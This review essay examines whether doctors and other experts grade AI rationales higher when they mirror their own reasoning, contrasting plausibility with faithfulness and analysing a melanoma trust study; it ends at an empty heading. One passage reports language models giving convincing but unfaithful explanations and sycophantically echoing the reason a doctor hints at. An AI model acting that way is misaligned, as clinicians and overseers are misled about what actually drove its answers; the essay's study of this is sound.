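# Do expert reviewers reward explanations that mirror their own reasoning?

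## What expert reviewers judge when they grade a model's reasons

AI models that advise professionals usually give reasons for their answers. A model that flags a hospital patient as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may add that the patient has a fever and a fast heart rate. A model that answers a legal question may state a rule and apply it to the client's facts. Researchers, companies and hospitals ask doctors, lawyers and analysts to grade these reasons, and people tend to treat a good grade as evidence that the model reasons well. But experts may give higher marks to reasons that match their own habits of reasoning, whether or not those reasons have anything to do with how the model reached its answer.

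### Who does the grading

Much of the grading in the research literature is done to compare models. For *PRBench* (2025), Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues recruited 182 law and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and the rubrics for scoring responses, which are lists of criteria set in advance. The rubrics contained 19,356 criteria, each with a weight between −10 and 10, so a response could lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. An automated grader then applied the rubrics to responses from 20 models. Other comparisons are much smaller, such as *TRIAGE* (2026), in which two clinicians rated the reasons behind medical risk predictions from 1 to 5 for consistency, correctness and helpfulness. *JudgmentBench* (2026) drew on lawyers at law firms to compare rubric scoring with asking which answer is better.

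Expert marks also influence the models themselves. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal questions, cites earlier work in which developers used rubrics as a training signal. Sometimes a second model grades in the experts' place. For *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* (2025), three doctors scored 100 explanations from each of five core methods, and the researchers then prompted a language model until its scores agreed with the doctors' 90% of the time. That model graded the remaining methods, presumably carrying over any preferences the three doctors had.

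At work, a professional reads a model's reasons to decide about one case, as when a doctor decides whether to act on a sepsis alert. A loan officer or compliance team may have to vouch for the reasons themselves, because in the United States a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the official interpretation of that rule requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so reasons that merely sound right would not satisfy it.

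### The terms

A rationale is the set of reasons a model gives for an answer, as text, highlighted passages or marked regions of an image. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes the common written forms: highlights of parts of the input, free-text explanations, and chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes out step by step before it answers. Correctness refers to the answer, so the sepsis alert is correct if the patient goes on to develop sepsis. The statements in the rationale can also be true or false, and medically sound or unsound, and a correct answer can come with an unsound rationale.

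Explainable AI research adds two further properties, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the standard account of how they differ. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to its reader. Faithfulness is how accurately the rationale reflects what produced the model's answer. A rationale can have either without the other. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a component that learns to write explanations by copying human ones will tend to convince people, but nothing in its training ties its explanations to the model's real process. They worried most about cases like a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

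Resemblance can also mean two things. Personal resemblance is how closely a rationale matches the reasoning that this reviewer gave or would give for the case. Expert alignment is how closely it uses the criteria that the profession regards as relevant. The second idea comes from *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores explanations against criteria that experts have vetted. *T-FIX* gives the example of two models that both correctly predict sepsis. One rationale mentions the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which clinicians would not put first. The other is expert-aligned because it lists a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and a positive result on SIRS, a bedside checklist for signs of inflammation. It could still have low personal resemblance for an intensive-care doctor who always starts from blood lactate, another sign on the clinicians'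 list. *T-FIX* lets users swap its criteria to suit one expert's priorities, and the more they do so, the closer the score comes to measuring personal resemblance.

Researchers do not always distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its resemblance to human reasoning. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, define a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning, so their definition already includes some likeness to the reader's thinking. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that many studies measure plausibility by how close a rationale comes to a single human explanation of the same case. This method cannot test whether people find familiar reasoning more convincing, because that assumption is built into the score. The same position paper stresses that plausibility depends on the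 reader. Technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader, while a doctor spots the error behind it.

### One alert, four rationales

Suppose a model correctly flags a ward patient as at high risk of sepsis in the next twelve hours. A familiar rationale for the alert is that the patient has a temperature of 102°F and a fast heart rate, and meets the SIRS criteria. An unfamiliar one is that staff ordered a lactate test at eleven at night.

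The late test has a real basis as a reason, though it looks odd. Hospitals collect routine blood samples early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round, and a test at another hour often means that somebody is worried about the patient. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of hospital data, reports that when clinicians order a test predicts death, in some cases better than the test's result does. A model can pick up such patterns even when nobody intends it to. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that doctors often order tests because they already suspect something, and that its prediction model still had partial access to the pattern of measurement.

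Suppose two models could each produce either text. One model's risk score depends on temperature and heart rate, and the other's depends on when staff order tests.

| What the doctor reads | Score depended on fever and heart rate | Score depended on the timing of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fever, fast heart rate, SIRS criteria met | Familiar and faithful | Familiar and unfaithful |
| Lactate test ordered at 11 p.m. | Unfamiliar and unfaithful | Unfamiliar and faithful |

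By reading alone, a doctor can tell the top row from the bottom row but not the left column from the right, because both cells in a row contain the same words. Checking the chart does not help either, because every statement in all four cells is true. The patient has a fever, and staff ordered the test at eleven.

If the hospital adopts the model because of the familiar but unfaithful rationale, its doctors will expect an alert for a feverish patient whom nobody has worried about yet. The model won't send one, because nobody has ordered a late test.

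To separate the columns, a tester has to intervene on the model. A perturbation test does this by changing the input or the stated reasons and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Here, a tester could set the temperature and heart rate to normal, leave the time of the order unchanged, and see whether the risk score falls.

### Why a reader's judgment cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg generalised the point in an opinion piece that reports no experiment. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who needs the explanation does not already understand the model and so has nothing to check the explanation against. They conclude that human judgment of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They also rule out scoring explanations against human-written reference answers,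 because these record what people think the model *should* have done.

Explanations can help people make better decisions without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misdescribe what the model had used.

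The argument is a little too strong, since understanding comes in degrees. A doctor who knows that the sepsis model never receives laboratory data can reject a rationale based on a lactate result. A doctor who sees the model cite fever for one patient but not for a very similar patient with the same fever has reason to be suspicious. But in both cases she is using knowledge about the model that the rationale did not give her. The argument seems right for a single convincing rationale read on its own.

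Some grading forms therefore imply that reviewers can judge more than they can. In *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians compared rationales from two models, and one of the qualities they rated was "evidence faithfulness". Physicians can usefully check a rationale against the evidence in the case, and all four sepsis rationales would pass that check. The rubric in *CLExEval* (2026) does not use the word "faithfulness". Its seven dimensions include use of case evidence, depth of justification and clinical plausibility, and none covers whether the rationale reflects the model's own process.

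In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) had four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compare pairs of written explanations for 50 intensive-care predictions. A language model had written each explanation from a numerical analysis of the predicting model. The specialists could see that analysis and judged which explanation was more faithful to it. The majority vote was a tie for 42 pairs, and the other eight were split four and four. Agreement between the specialists was no better than chance (a kappa of −0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One specialist called 45 ties and another called none.

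This is direct evidence about expert ratings, but only weak evidence that experts fail at judging faithfulness. Both explanations in a pair may have been about equally faithful, which would make a tie the right answer. The specialists were also judging faithfulness to an analysis of the model, not to the model itself.

### Measures of faithfulness disagree too

If readers cannot supply a measure of faithfulness, tests on the model have to, and different tests can give opposite verdicts. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small constructed example. A model with four inputs gives a case a score of 20. One explanation names inputs 2 and 3 as the important ones. A rival explanation names inputs 3 and 4. Two standard tests apply:

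- *Sufficiency* is the score on all inputs minus the score on the named inputs alone. A small drop is good, because it means that the named inputs carry most of the answer. The drop is 13 for inputs 2 and 3, and 14 for inputs 3 and 4.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the score on all inputs minus the score once the tester removes the named ones. Here a large drop is good, because it means that the answer depended on them. The drop is 15 for inputs 2 and 3, and 19 for inputs 3 and 4.

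So inputs 2 and 3 make the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, and inputs 3 and 4 by comprehensiveness. Neither test is wrong, because a list of important inputs can mean either that these inputs are enough to produce the answer or that the answer would change without them. Suppose a sepsis model raises the alarm for either a fever or a late test, and a patient has both. A rationale that names only the fever does well on sufficiency, because the fever alone triggers the alarm, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the late test still triggers it when the fever is removed.

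Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, and that the purpose of the explanation has to determine the missing details. Their analysis covers highlights and numerical importance scores; free text may be even harder to assess. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that perturbation tests work well on the explanations that language models write about themselves: the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, deleting a comma can change a prediction, and a model may still answer from what it learned in training after the tester has removed the relevant words. Any claim that experts can or cannot recognise a faithful rationale therefore depends on the test used to measure faithfulness.

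### Why the effect of resemblance is hard to isolate

Doctors know the fever rationale well because fever and a fast heart rate do accompany sepsis. The reasons familiar to a profession have generally worked. A doctor who gives the fever rationale a high mark may be favouring her own way of thinking, recognising good medicine, or both.

She may also have a good reason to mark the late-test rationale down. In effect, she learns from it that a colleague was already worried. She could accept that it is true and faithful and still find it of little use.

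A hypothetical example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose reviewers care only about soundness, giving 4 points to every sound rationale and 2 to every unsound one. If 80% of familiar rationales are sound, compared with 50% of unfamiliar ones, the familiar rationales will average 3.6 points and the unfamiliar ones 3.0, even though the reviewers have no preference for familiar reasoning.

Physicians in *MedGuideX* compared two models' rationales for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, so the correctness of the answer could not explain their choices. They preferred the MedGuideX rationales for completeness by 36 to 3. In a separate measurement, that model's rationales covered 62.8% of the reasoning steps in clinicians' reference explanations, against 50.8% for GPT-5.0. The physicians may have preferred reasoning that resembled a clinician's or simply reasoning that left less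 out, and the study's design cannot separate the two. The selection of cases also favoured MedGuideX.

Reviewers' grades for a model's reasons also partly reflect whether they agree with its answer. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023), doctors reviewed 500 diagnoses with explanations and checked an explanation for errors only if they had first accepted the diagnosis. They therefore graded correctness only for explanations of diagnoses they already agreed with.

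The quantity to measure is the resemblance effect: the rise in a reviewer's rating caused by resemblance alone, with the answer's correctness and the rationale's faithfulness held fixed. As a formula,

resemblance effect = average rating if the rationale resembles the reviewer's reasoning − average rating if it does not,

for the same answer and the same degree of faithfulness. The two rationales should also match in soundness, completeness and clarity, or the gap in the invented example will creep back in.

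A study can come close to testing whether reviewers favour their own reasoning by giving the same texts to different reviewers. Suppose one doctor reasons from fever and heart rate, another starts from lactate, and both rate a fever rationale and a lactate rationale for the same correct alert. Both rationales are expert-aligned, but each resembles only one doctor's reasoning. If each doctor prefers the rationale that resembles her own reasoning, neither a general difference in quality between the texts nor one doctor's stricter marking can explain the result. This still would not prove an error, since a doctor may reason from lactate because she believes, perhaps rightly, that it is the better sign.

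Two known biases could distort the marks. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept claims more readily when they agree with what one already believes, and it would produce a resemblance effect. For example, a doctor who already suspects sepsis because of the fever would scrutinize the fever rationale less. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own knowledge or the evidence contradicts it. It would tend to raise the marks for all the rationales, including the late-test one, and so could hide a resemblance effect in a study where reviewers approve of nearly everything.

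## Three views of what an expert's approval shows

Suppose a doctor reads the fever rationale for a correct sepsis alert and gives it five points out of five. Some researchers would conclude only that the rationale persuaded her, probably because it resembled her own thinking. Others would count the resemblance as a merit, because doctors can check familiar reasons and medicine has already tested them. A third group would disregard the score and ask how well the alerts work on patients. These are the persuasion view, the shared-knowledge view and the validation view, though few writers hold any of them exactly as described here. The works that defend them are mostly opinion papers and literature reviews, so this section contains mostly arguments and hypothetical cases, with few measurements.

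### The persuasion view

Agarwal and colleagues set out an early version of this view in 2024, with examples from GPT-3.5, by now an old model. Agarwal and colleagues were writing about language models in general. With a last step added for expert reviewers, the argument runs:

1. Developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing, which rewards human-like answers.
2. They then train the models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters reward explanations that seem coherent to them.
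3. Neither kind of training compares an explanation with what produced the answer, so a model can learn to convince without being faithful, like the explanation-writing component in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.
4. An expert reviewer is in the same position as the raters, so her approval leaves faithfulness open.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented case. A language model trained on old medical records predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin level as the reasons. The physician finds these reasons medically sensible and accepts the prediction without checking further. But the prediction actually depended on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the weekday of the appointment. It may therefore have no medical basis, whereas the late-test sepsis model at least used a fact that carries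 information about the patient's health.

In a 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues give further reasons to doubt models' explanations of their own answers. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, with no record of how it reached the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Language models also tend to agree with their users, and this tendency, called sycophancy, bears directly on personal resemblance. If a doctor's question reveals that she suspects sepsis because of the fever, a sycophantic model will tend to give the fever as its reason, and she will then be evaluating her own idea.

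A related problem arises with saliency maps, which many diagnostic image models use to explain their output. Bright regions in a saliency map mark the parts of the image that most affected the diagnosis. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such a map shows which parts of the image a network used but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" in a photograph looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute" in the same photograph. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably find it sensible.

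When an explanation leaves out the system's reasons, readers supply their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) develops Rudin's objection with a case from skin cancer. A system diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of the lesion. The dermatologist looks there, finds a real sign of melanoma, and assumes that the system used it. But she knows only which region the system used. If that region also contains a ruler or a surgical pen mark, which can also be correlated with the diagnosis, the system may have used that instead.

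When a reviewer supplies the missing reason herself, the explanation is almost certain to closely resemble her own reasoning. Written rationales have gaps too. A rationale that names a temperature of 102°F leaves out how much the temperature mattered and what the model would have done at 100°F. A doctor may well assume that the model weighs temperature as she does.

The training argument shows that a convincing rationale can be unfaithful, not that most are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026), which Herrewijnen and colleagues cite, defends models' explanations of themselves on the ground that they help predict what the models will do. The training argument also doesn't cover models that people can read directly, which Rudin recommends building, because an expert who reads one is reading the model itself. One example is a list of three if-then rules that uses age,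 sex and past offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

A defender of the persuasion view can accept both points. Researchers who know that a model's rationales are faithful learned it from tests on the model or from its design. Experts' marks add to that knowledge only if more faithful rationales get higher marks.

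Some uses do not require a faithful rationale. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a model what 5! is. The student needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and would learn nothing from being told that the model had memorised the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that professionals should treat a model's explanations as arguments to weigh. A model could list the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. An expert's approval would then show, roughly, that the argument is good.

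Yet the same paper warns that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which is hard to reconcile with treating explanations as arguments. If a doctor can assess the argument for herself, its source should not matter. Perhaps both claims can hold, but in different cases. The source doesn't matter if she relies on the argument alone, but if she also counts the model's answer as evidence, as she presumably does with a sepsis alert, she needs to know what that answer depended on.

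### The shared-knowledge view

*T-FIX*, a benchmark paper by Havaldar and colleagues, says that expert users expect "explanations that mirror professional reasoning" as well as correct answers. Two premises support giving them such explanations. The first is that experts can check familiar reasons. A doctor can look up the patient's temperature, and she knows from training how much a fever should worry her. The second is that a profession's criteria rest on evidence collected over many patients. *T-FIX* describes expert alignment as a test of "epistemic validity", meaning grounding in established scientific knowledge. If both premises hold, developers should want models to reason as experts do, and reviewers are right to reward models that do.

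Even a faithful rationale can fail this test. If a model relies on a patient's visible distress, a rationale that cites distress is faithful, but the model may still miss a patient who is feverish but calm. Havaldar and colleagues treat expert alignment as separate from faithfulness. They do not claim that an expert-aligned rationale reveals how the model works, so they do not dispute the persuasion view on that point.

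The argument supports expert alignment much better than personal resemblance. The intensive-care doctor who starts from lactate may give a lactate rationale an extra point because it follows her own order of thought. The profession's accumulated evidence justifies that point only if lactate is the better place to start. The two kinds of resemblance differ less where a profession is divided, because a list of "expert" criteria may represent only one school. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of explainability in clinical decision support, notes that clinicians do not agree on any ground truth for some cases. Chanda and colleagues report a milder division among dermatologists, who have both a metaphorical and a descriptive vocabulary for what they see in a magnified lesion. They acknowledge that choosing one could alienate people who use the other.

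Chanda and colleagues want human-like explanations for practical reasons. The clinician is responsible for a diagnosis, and neural networks pick up every feature that correlates with the right answer, including accidental ones, so a careful clinician will hesitate to use a system she cannot follow. They also read the European Union's data protection law as requiring users to be able to interpret every decision based on an algorithm. Rudin had found it unclear whether an explanation under that law must be accurate, complete or faithful. If not, a rationale that merely satisfies experts might comply.

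Chanda and colleagues built a system around dermatologists' criteria to close the gap that saliency maps leave. The network looks for signs from a list that dermatologists approved, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion, and the system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma signs. During training, the network's score also improved when it focused on the regions that dermatologists had marked. The system shows dermatologists the name and location of each sign it finds.

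This improves on a rationale that a model writes after the fact, because the named signs determine the diagnosis. But when the system reports grey patterns at a certain spot, the reader still cannot tell whether the network detected greyness or something that tends to accompany it. Training the network to look in the right place makes it more likely that it detected greyness, but does not establish it.

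Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that guiding the system towards human-like explanations sacrifices "the AI's potential ability to recognize patterns that humans do not observe". They judge that in safety-critical work such as melanoma detection, users gain more from familiar explanations that they can verify. In their tests, the system was about as accurate as a similar network trained without the dermatologists' annotations (81% against 80%). That is reassuring for a network of this size trained on about 2,600 images, but it doesn't show what a much larger model might find without such guidance.

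A model restricted to a profession's accepted signs would miss patterns like the late laboratory test. Rudin's partial answer is that an interpretable model might also find a pattern important enough for an opaque model to use, and people could then see it. This argument supports transparent reasons, but those may be quite unfamiliar. If an interpretable model relied on the hour of the test, reviewers who reward familiarity would mark it down for giving an odd reason.

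*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial on a collection of research papers, offers a sensible compromise. It recommends that researchers who build experts' assumptions into a model also test it where those assumptions are incomplete or inappropriate. For the sepsis model, that would mean looking for patients who deteriorate without a fever or a fast heart rate.

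### The validation view

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is the best-known statement of this view in medicine. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general. They object to using explanations for individual patients, because a user often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible and falls back on unjustified intuition. Chanda and colleagues report that Ghassemi and her colleagues would instead establish a system's reliability by validating it thoroughly on data from where it was developed and from elsewhere. A doctor's mark for one sepsis rationale is the kind of intuition they distrust.

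Doctors in many areas of medicine already use treatments because they work, with little idea of how, as they did for decades with lithium and paracetamol. The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that it would be a double standard to require explanations for a model's outputs when medicine does not require them for a drug's effects. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote London's claim that results from rigorous testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. They add that doctors diagnose some illnesses as idiopathic, meaning that nobody knows the cause, and patients still give informed consent to treatment.

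This position has substantial support. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, counted 44 publications on whether decision-support systems must be explainable to be ethically acceptable. It found 27 against such a requirement, some of them only in certain contexts, and 17 in favor. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

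Some who hold this view also argue that explanations do harm. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make a wrong prediction harder to recognise. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises an argument by Babic and colleagues that after-the-fact rationales produce "ersatz understanding", because readers feel better informed about a model that remains as opaque as before.

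Blackman and Veerapen also give a mathematical argument about cost. The explainable models are a subset of all possible models for a task, so

best performance among explainable models ≤ best performance among all models.

A requirement to explain can therefore never raise the best attainable performance, and it may lower it. The same is true of a requirement to use a profession's own criteria, which leaves even fewer models to choose from. But this reasoning compares the best models that could exist, and developers have to use the ones they find. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and processing it again, so being able to understand the model led to better predictions on that project.

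One argument against relying on validation alone is that a model's performance can change with the setting. Critics whom Blackman and Veerapen quote point to a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand, because the lighting was poor. The critics argue that a drug's effect usually carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model may perform badly in another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers should disclose how they trained and tested a model, so that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data. They seem right about this example, because a reviewer's approval of a convincing rationale would not have improved the lighting or warned anyone about it.

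A pneumonia model is a much better example of why experts should see a model's reasons. It learned that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of severe pneumonia. The patients with asthma had done well because doctors sent them to intensive care, so using the model to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them. London answers that the model was accurate about patients under standard care, and that with fuller data on treatment even a simple system would learn how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. That may be so, but somebody has to notice that the data are missing. The model could have passed a test of predictive accuracy at the same hospital, because the patients with asthma there really did survive, but a doctor who read "asthma, therefore lower risk" would have objected at once.

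The example partly supports the shared-knowledge view, because a doctor can use medical knowledge to spot the fault. But she can do so only if the rationale is faithful. If a language model had written a more conventional explanation that left out the asthma, she would have had nothing to object to. A doctor who objects to the asthma reason because it is unfamiliar may also object to the late-test reason on the same ground, even though a late test is a real sign of trouble. Her disapproval is therefore a good reason to investigate the model, but not to reject it outright.

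Cinà and colleagues make a similar reply to Ghassemi and her co-authors. They accept the criticism for images. When a map highlights the area around a kidney, nobody can be sure that the model has recognised a kidney, because single pixels mean nothing on their own. But entries in a health record have clear meanings, so if an explanation singles out body mass index and glucose, a clinician may be able to judge whether the prediction makes sense. She may also distrust it because the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. Clinicians who report such odd reasons could help a hospital discover a fault that affects many patients.

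This addresses only part of the criticism. With a clear label, the clinician knows what the input was, but she still has to assume that the explanation method picked out the inputs that mattered. If it did not, she is again judging only whether the explanation is plausible.

Cinà and colleagues also argue that a hospital doesn't have to choose between validating a system and explaining it. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients whom doctors treat. Developers could save effort by discarding clinically implausible models before a trial begins, although this filter would probably remove the late-test model along with the asthma one. Another worry is that users believe explanations that confirm what they already think, and Cinà and colleagues answer that users need training. They point out that researchers misuse *p*-values all the time, yet nobody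 takes that as a reason to abandon significance testing. The comparison shows that a tool can be worth keeping despite misuse, but experiments would have to test whether training weakens confirmation bias in a doctor reading a rationale.

Other critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review observe that people do not respond to an algorithm's output as they do to their own judgment or a colleague's advice, so an accurate system can fail to improve anyone's health. In a related reply to Ghassemi and her co-authors, Chanda and colleagues agree that validation matters, but think clinicians will make better diagnoses only if they can understand a reliable system well enough to trust it for good reasons. A supporter of validation can accommodate this by testing the doctor and the system together. If explanations help, patients should do better when doctors have them, regardless of how the doctors rate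 the explanations.

### Four factual questions

Part of the disagreement is about priorities, such as how much accuracy a hospital should give up to get explanations its doctors can follow. Evidence can settle much of the rest, in particular four questions.

The persuasion view predicts that experts will rate an explanation higher when it resembles their own reasoning, even if its correctness and faithfulness stay the same. Supporters of the shared-knowledge view would welcome higher ratings for explanations that align with expert reasoning in general. They would have more trouble if each doctor favoured her own route to the diagnosis over an equally sound one, because the profession's tested knowledge would not explain that preference.

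If experts reliably gave higher ratings to rationales that did better on perturbation tests of faithfulness, the persuasion view's central claim would be wrong. Havaldar and colleagues could accept either result, since they measure expert alignment separately from faithfulness. The result matters more to Chanda and colleagues, because they want clinicians to trust a system based on what its explanations reveal.

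**Does expertise protect against wrong advice?** The shared-knowledge view holds only if experts use familiar reasons to catch errors. Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. A familiar rationale might make a wrong answer easier to accept. The editorial on healthcare explanations describes a suitable test, in which experts see the same predictions with and without explanations, and researchers compare how many errors they detect and how much good advice they reject.

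Agarwal and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings works against faithfulness. On the shared-knowledge view, training a model to satisfy experts should improve its reasoning and therefore its answers. Both could be true of the same model. Experts' ratings might also be a fair guide to quality when developers first collect them, but a worse one after thousands of rounds of training the model to raise them.

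## Do clinicians give higher marks to reasoning like their own?

Clinicians probably favour reasoning like their own, but the measured link is small and appears only for some diagnoses. Their trust in a model is much more closely linked to whether it reached the same conclusion as they did. Chanda and colleagues came closest to a direct test in their study of a melanoma system they had built around dermatologists' criteria. They recorded each clinician's reasons for a diagnosis before showing the system's reasons, so they could measure how similar the two were in each case. Most other studies compare conclusions or ask clinicians which explanations they like, which gives only indirect evidence on whether similar reasoning matters.

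### How the melanoma study measured resemblance

In the second half of 2022, 116 clinicians completed the study: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant who specialised in skin cancer screening. Each received 15 magnified photographs of skin lesions, one of them a repeat. About half showed melanomas and half showed nevi, which are harmless moles. The clinicians went through the photographs three times:

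1. They diagnosed each lesion without help, chose the signs that explained their diagnosis from a fixed list, and marked where they saw them.
2. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions again, this time with the system's diagnosis beside each one but no reasons. They rated their trust in that diagnosis from 1 to 10.
3. After at least two more weeks, they saw the lesions with the system's diagnosis and its reasons, meaning the signs it had detected and their locations. They rated their trust again.

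Nobody told the clinicians that they had seen the lesions before. Seven of the 116 clinicians came from a pilot study and skipped the first phase, so the comparison of reasons can include at most 109.

Chanda and colleagues scored the overlap between a clinician's reasons and the system's with the Sørensen-Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of signs on both the system's and the clinician's lists, FP is the number only on the system's list, and FN is the number only on the clinician's list. The result ranges from 0 for no shared signs to 1 for identical lists.

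Suppose a clinician chose grey patterns and black dots at the edge of a lesion, and the system named grey patterns and irregular blood vessels. They share one sign and each has one the other lacks, so the overlap is 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. If the system had named irregular blood vessels and white lines, the overlap would be 0, even though all four are accepted signs of melanoma.

The coefficient therefore counts only exact matches, not closely related reasons. Most lists were presumably short, so a single match can change a score considerably. The median overlap between clinicians and the system was close to zero, while some cases reached nearly 1. Such a coarse measure could easily hide part of a real link between resemblance and trust.

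### A small link between shared reasons and trust

Chanda and colleagues looked only at cases in which the clinician and the system gave the same diagnosis, so that differences in agreement would not affect the comparison. They then calculated a rank correlation between overlap and trust, which would be 1 if more overlap always went with more trust and 0 if trust tended neither to rise nor to fall with overlap. Each "reading" in the table is one clinician's assessment of one photograph.

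| Readings with the same diagnosis | Number | Correlation of overlap with trust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with reasons shown | 871 | 0.087 | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| Both said melanoma | 366 | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| Both said nevus | 505 | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.02 |
| All, with no reasons shown | 866 | −0.05 | −0.10 to 0.01 |

The overall correlation, 0.087, is tiny. Its square, a rough measure of how much of the variation in one ranking is shared with the other, is less than 1%. For melanoma, the squared correlation is about 5%.

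The last row suggests that seeing the shared reasons made some difference to clinicians' trust. In the second phase, when clinicians saw only the diagnosis, overlap did not go with trust. It should have if textbook cases alone explained the link between the two. In those cases everybody picks the same signs and nobody doubts the diagnosis, so overlap and trust could both be high even if clinicians ignored the system's reasons.

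Chanda and colleagues report this check only for the two diagnoses combined. Melanoma is the only group with a sizeable correlation, so a few textbook melanomas could still account for part of it.

The paper also gives two different counts of melanoma readings, 366 for the average overlap and 567 for the correlation. Only 366 fits, because 366 + 505 = 871. The other number may be a slip, but the interval around 0.23 is also oddly lopsided, so the exact size of the melanoma correlation may not be reliable.

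For nevi, clinicians trusted the system slightly less when its reasons matched theirs. Chanda and colleagues attribute this to how the training images were labelled. One dermatologist labelled all 3,611 images and gave "melanoma simulator", a term for a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, as the explanation for most of the nevi. The system learned to give this reason more often than any other, and many clinicians disagreed with it.

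That could explain why there was no positive correlation, but it less easily explains why there was a negative one. Perhaps a reason's meaning can lower a clinician's trust even when she chose the same reason herself. A clinician who chose "melanoma simulator" had noticed that the mole looked dangerous. When the system gives the same reason for calling the mole harmless, it also reminds her that the mole resembles a cancer.

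Another difficulty is that the analysis pools readings from about a hundred people. Some clinicians may know the list of signs well, and so both match the system more often and trust it more on every case. The pooled readings would then show a correlation between matching and trust, even if no individual clinician trusted the system more when it gave her own reasons.

Chanda and colleagues also asked clinicians how much they trusted the system's decision. They did not ask them to grade the system's reasons, which the rubric in *CLExEval* does. A clinician might think an explanation is excellent and still distrust the diagnosis, or the reverse. The study is direct evidence about resemblance and trust, but only indirect evidence about the marks that reviewers give to rationales.

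### Clinicians differ from one another

Clinicians who looked at the same lesion had an average overlap of only 0.28 with each other, across 5,165 pairs. The average overlap between clinicians and the system was 0.27. The system's reasons therefore resembled a clinician's about as much as a colleague's did, which is a more exact description than Chanda and colleagues' claim that the system is strongly aligned with clinicians.

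The figure is low partly because some clinicians disagreed about the diagnosis. The list has separate signs for melanomas and nevi, so those clinicians would choose mostly different signs. Even so, dermatologists clearly do not share a single way of reasoning that a model could copy. The same rationale can closely resemble one reviewer's reasoning and have nothing in common with another's.

This variety allows a better test. Several clinicians saw each lesion with the same explanation, and they had often chosen different signs in the first phase, so researchers could check whether the clinicians whose signs matched the explanation trusted the system more than the others did.

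The published correlations do not compare clinicians on the same lesion in this way. But Chanda and colleagues have made the clinicians' responses public, so other researchers could run the comparison without recruiting new participants. It would be the most useful low-effort addition to this literature. A positive result would also be hard to explain on the shared-knowledge view, since all the signs come from a list that dermatologists approved.

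### A large gap between agreement and disagreement

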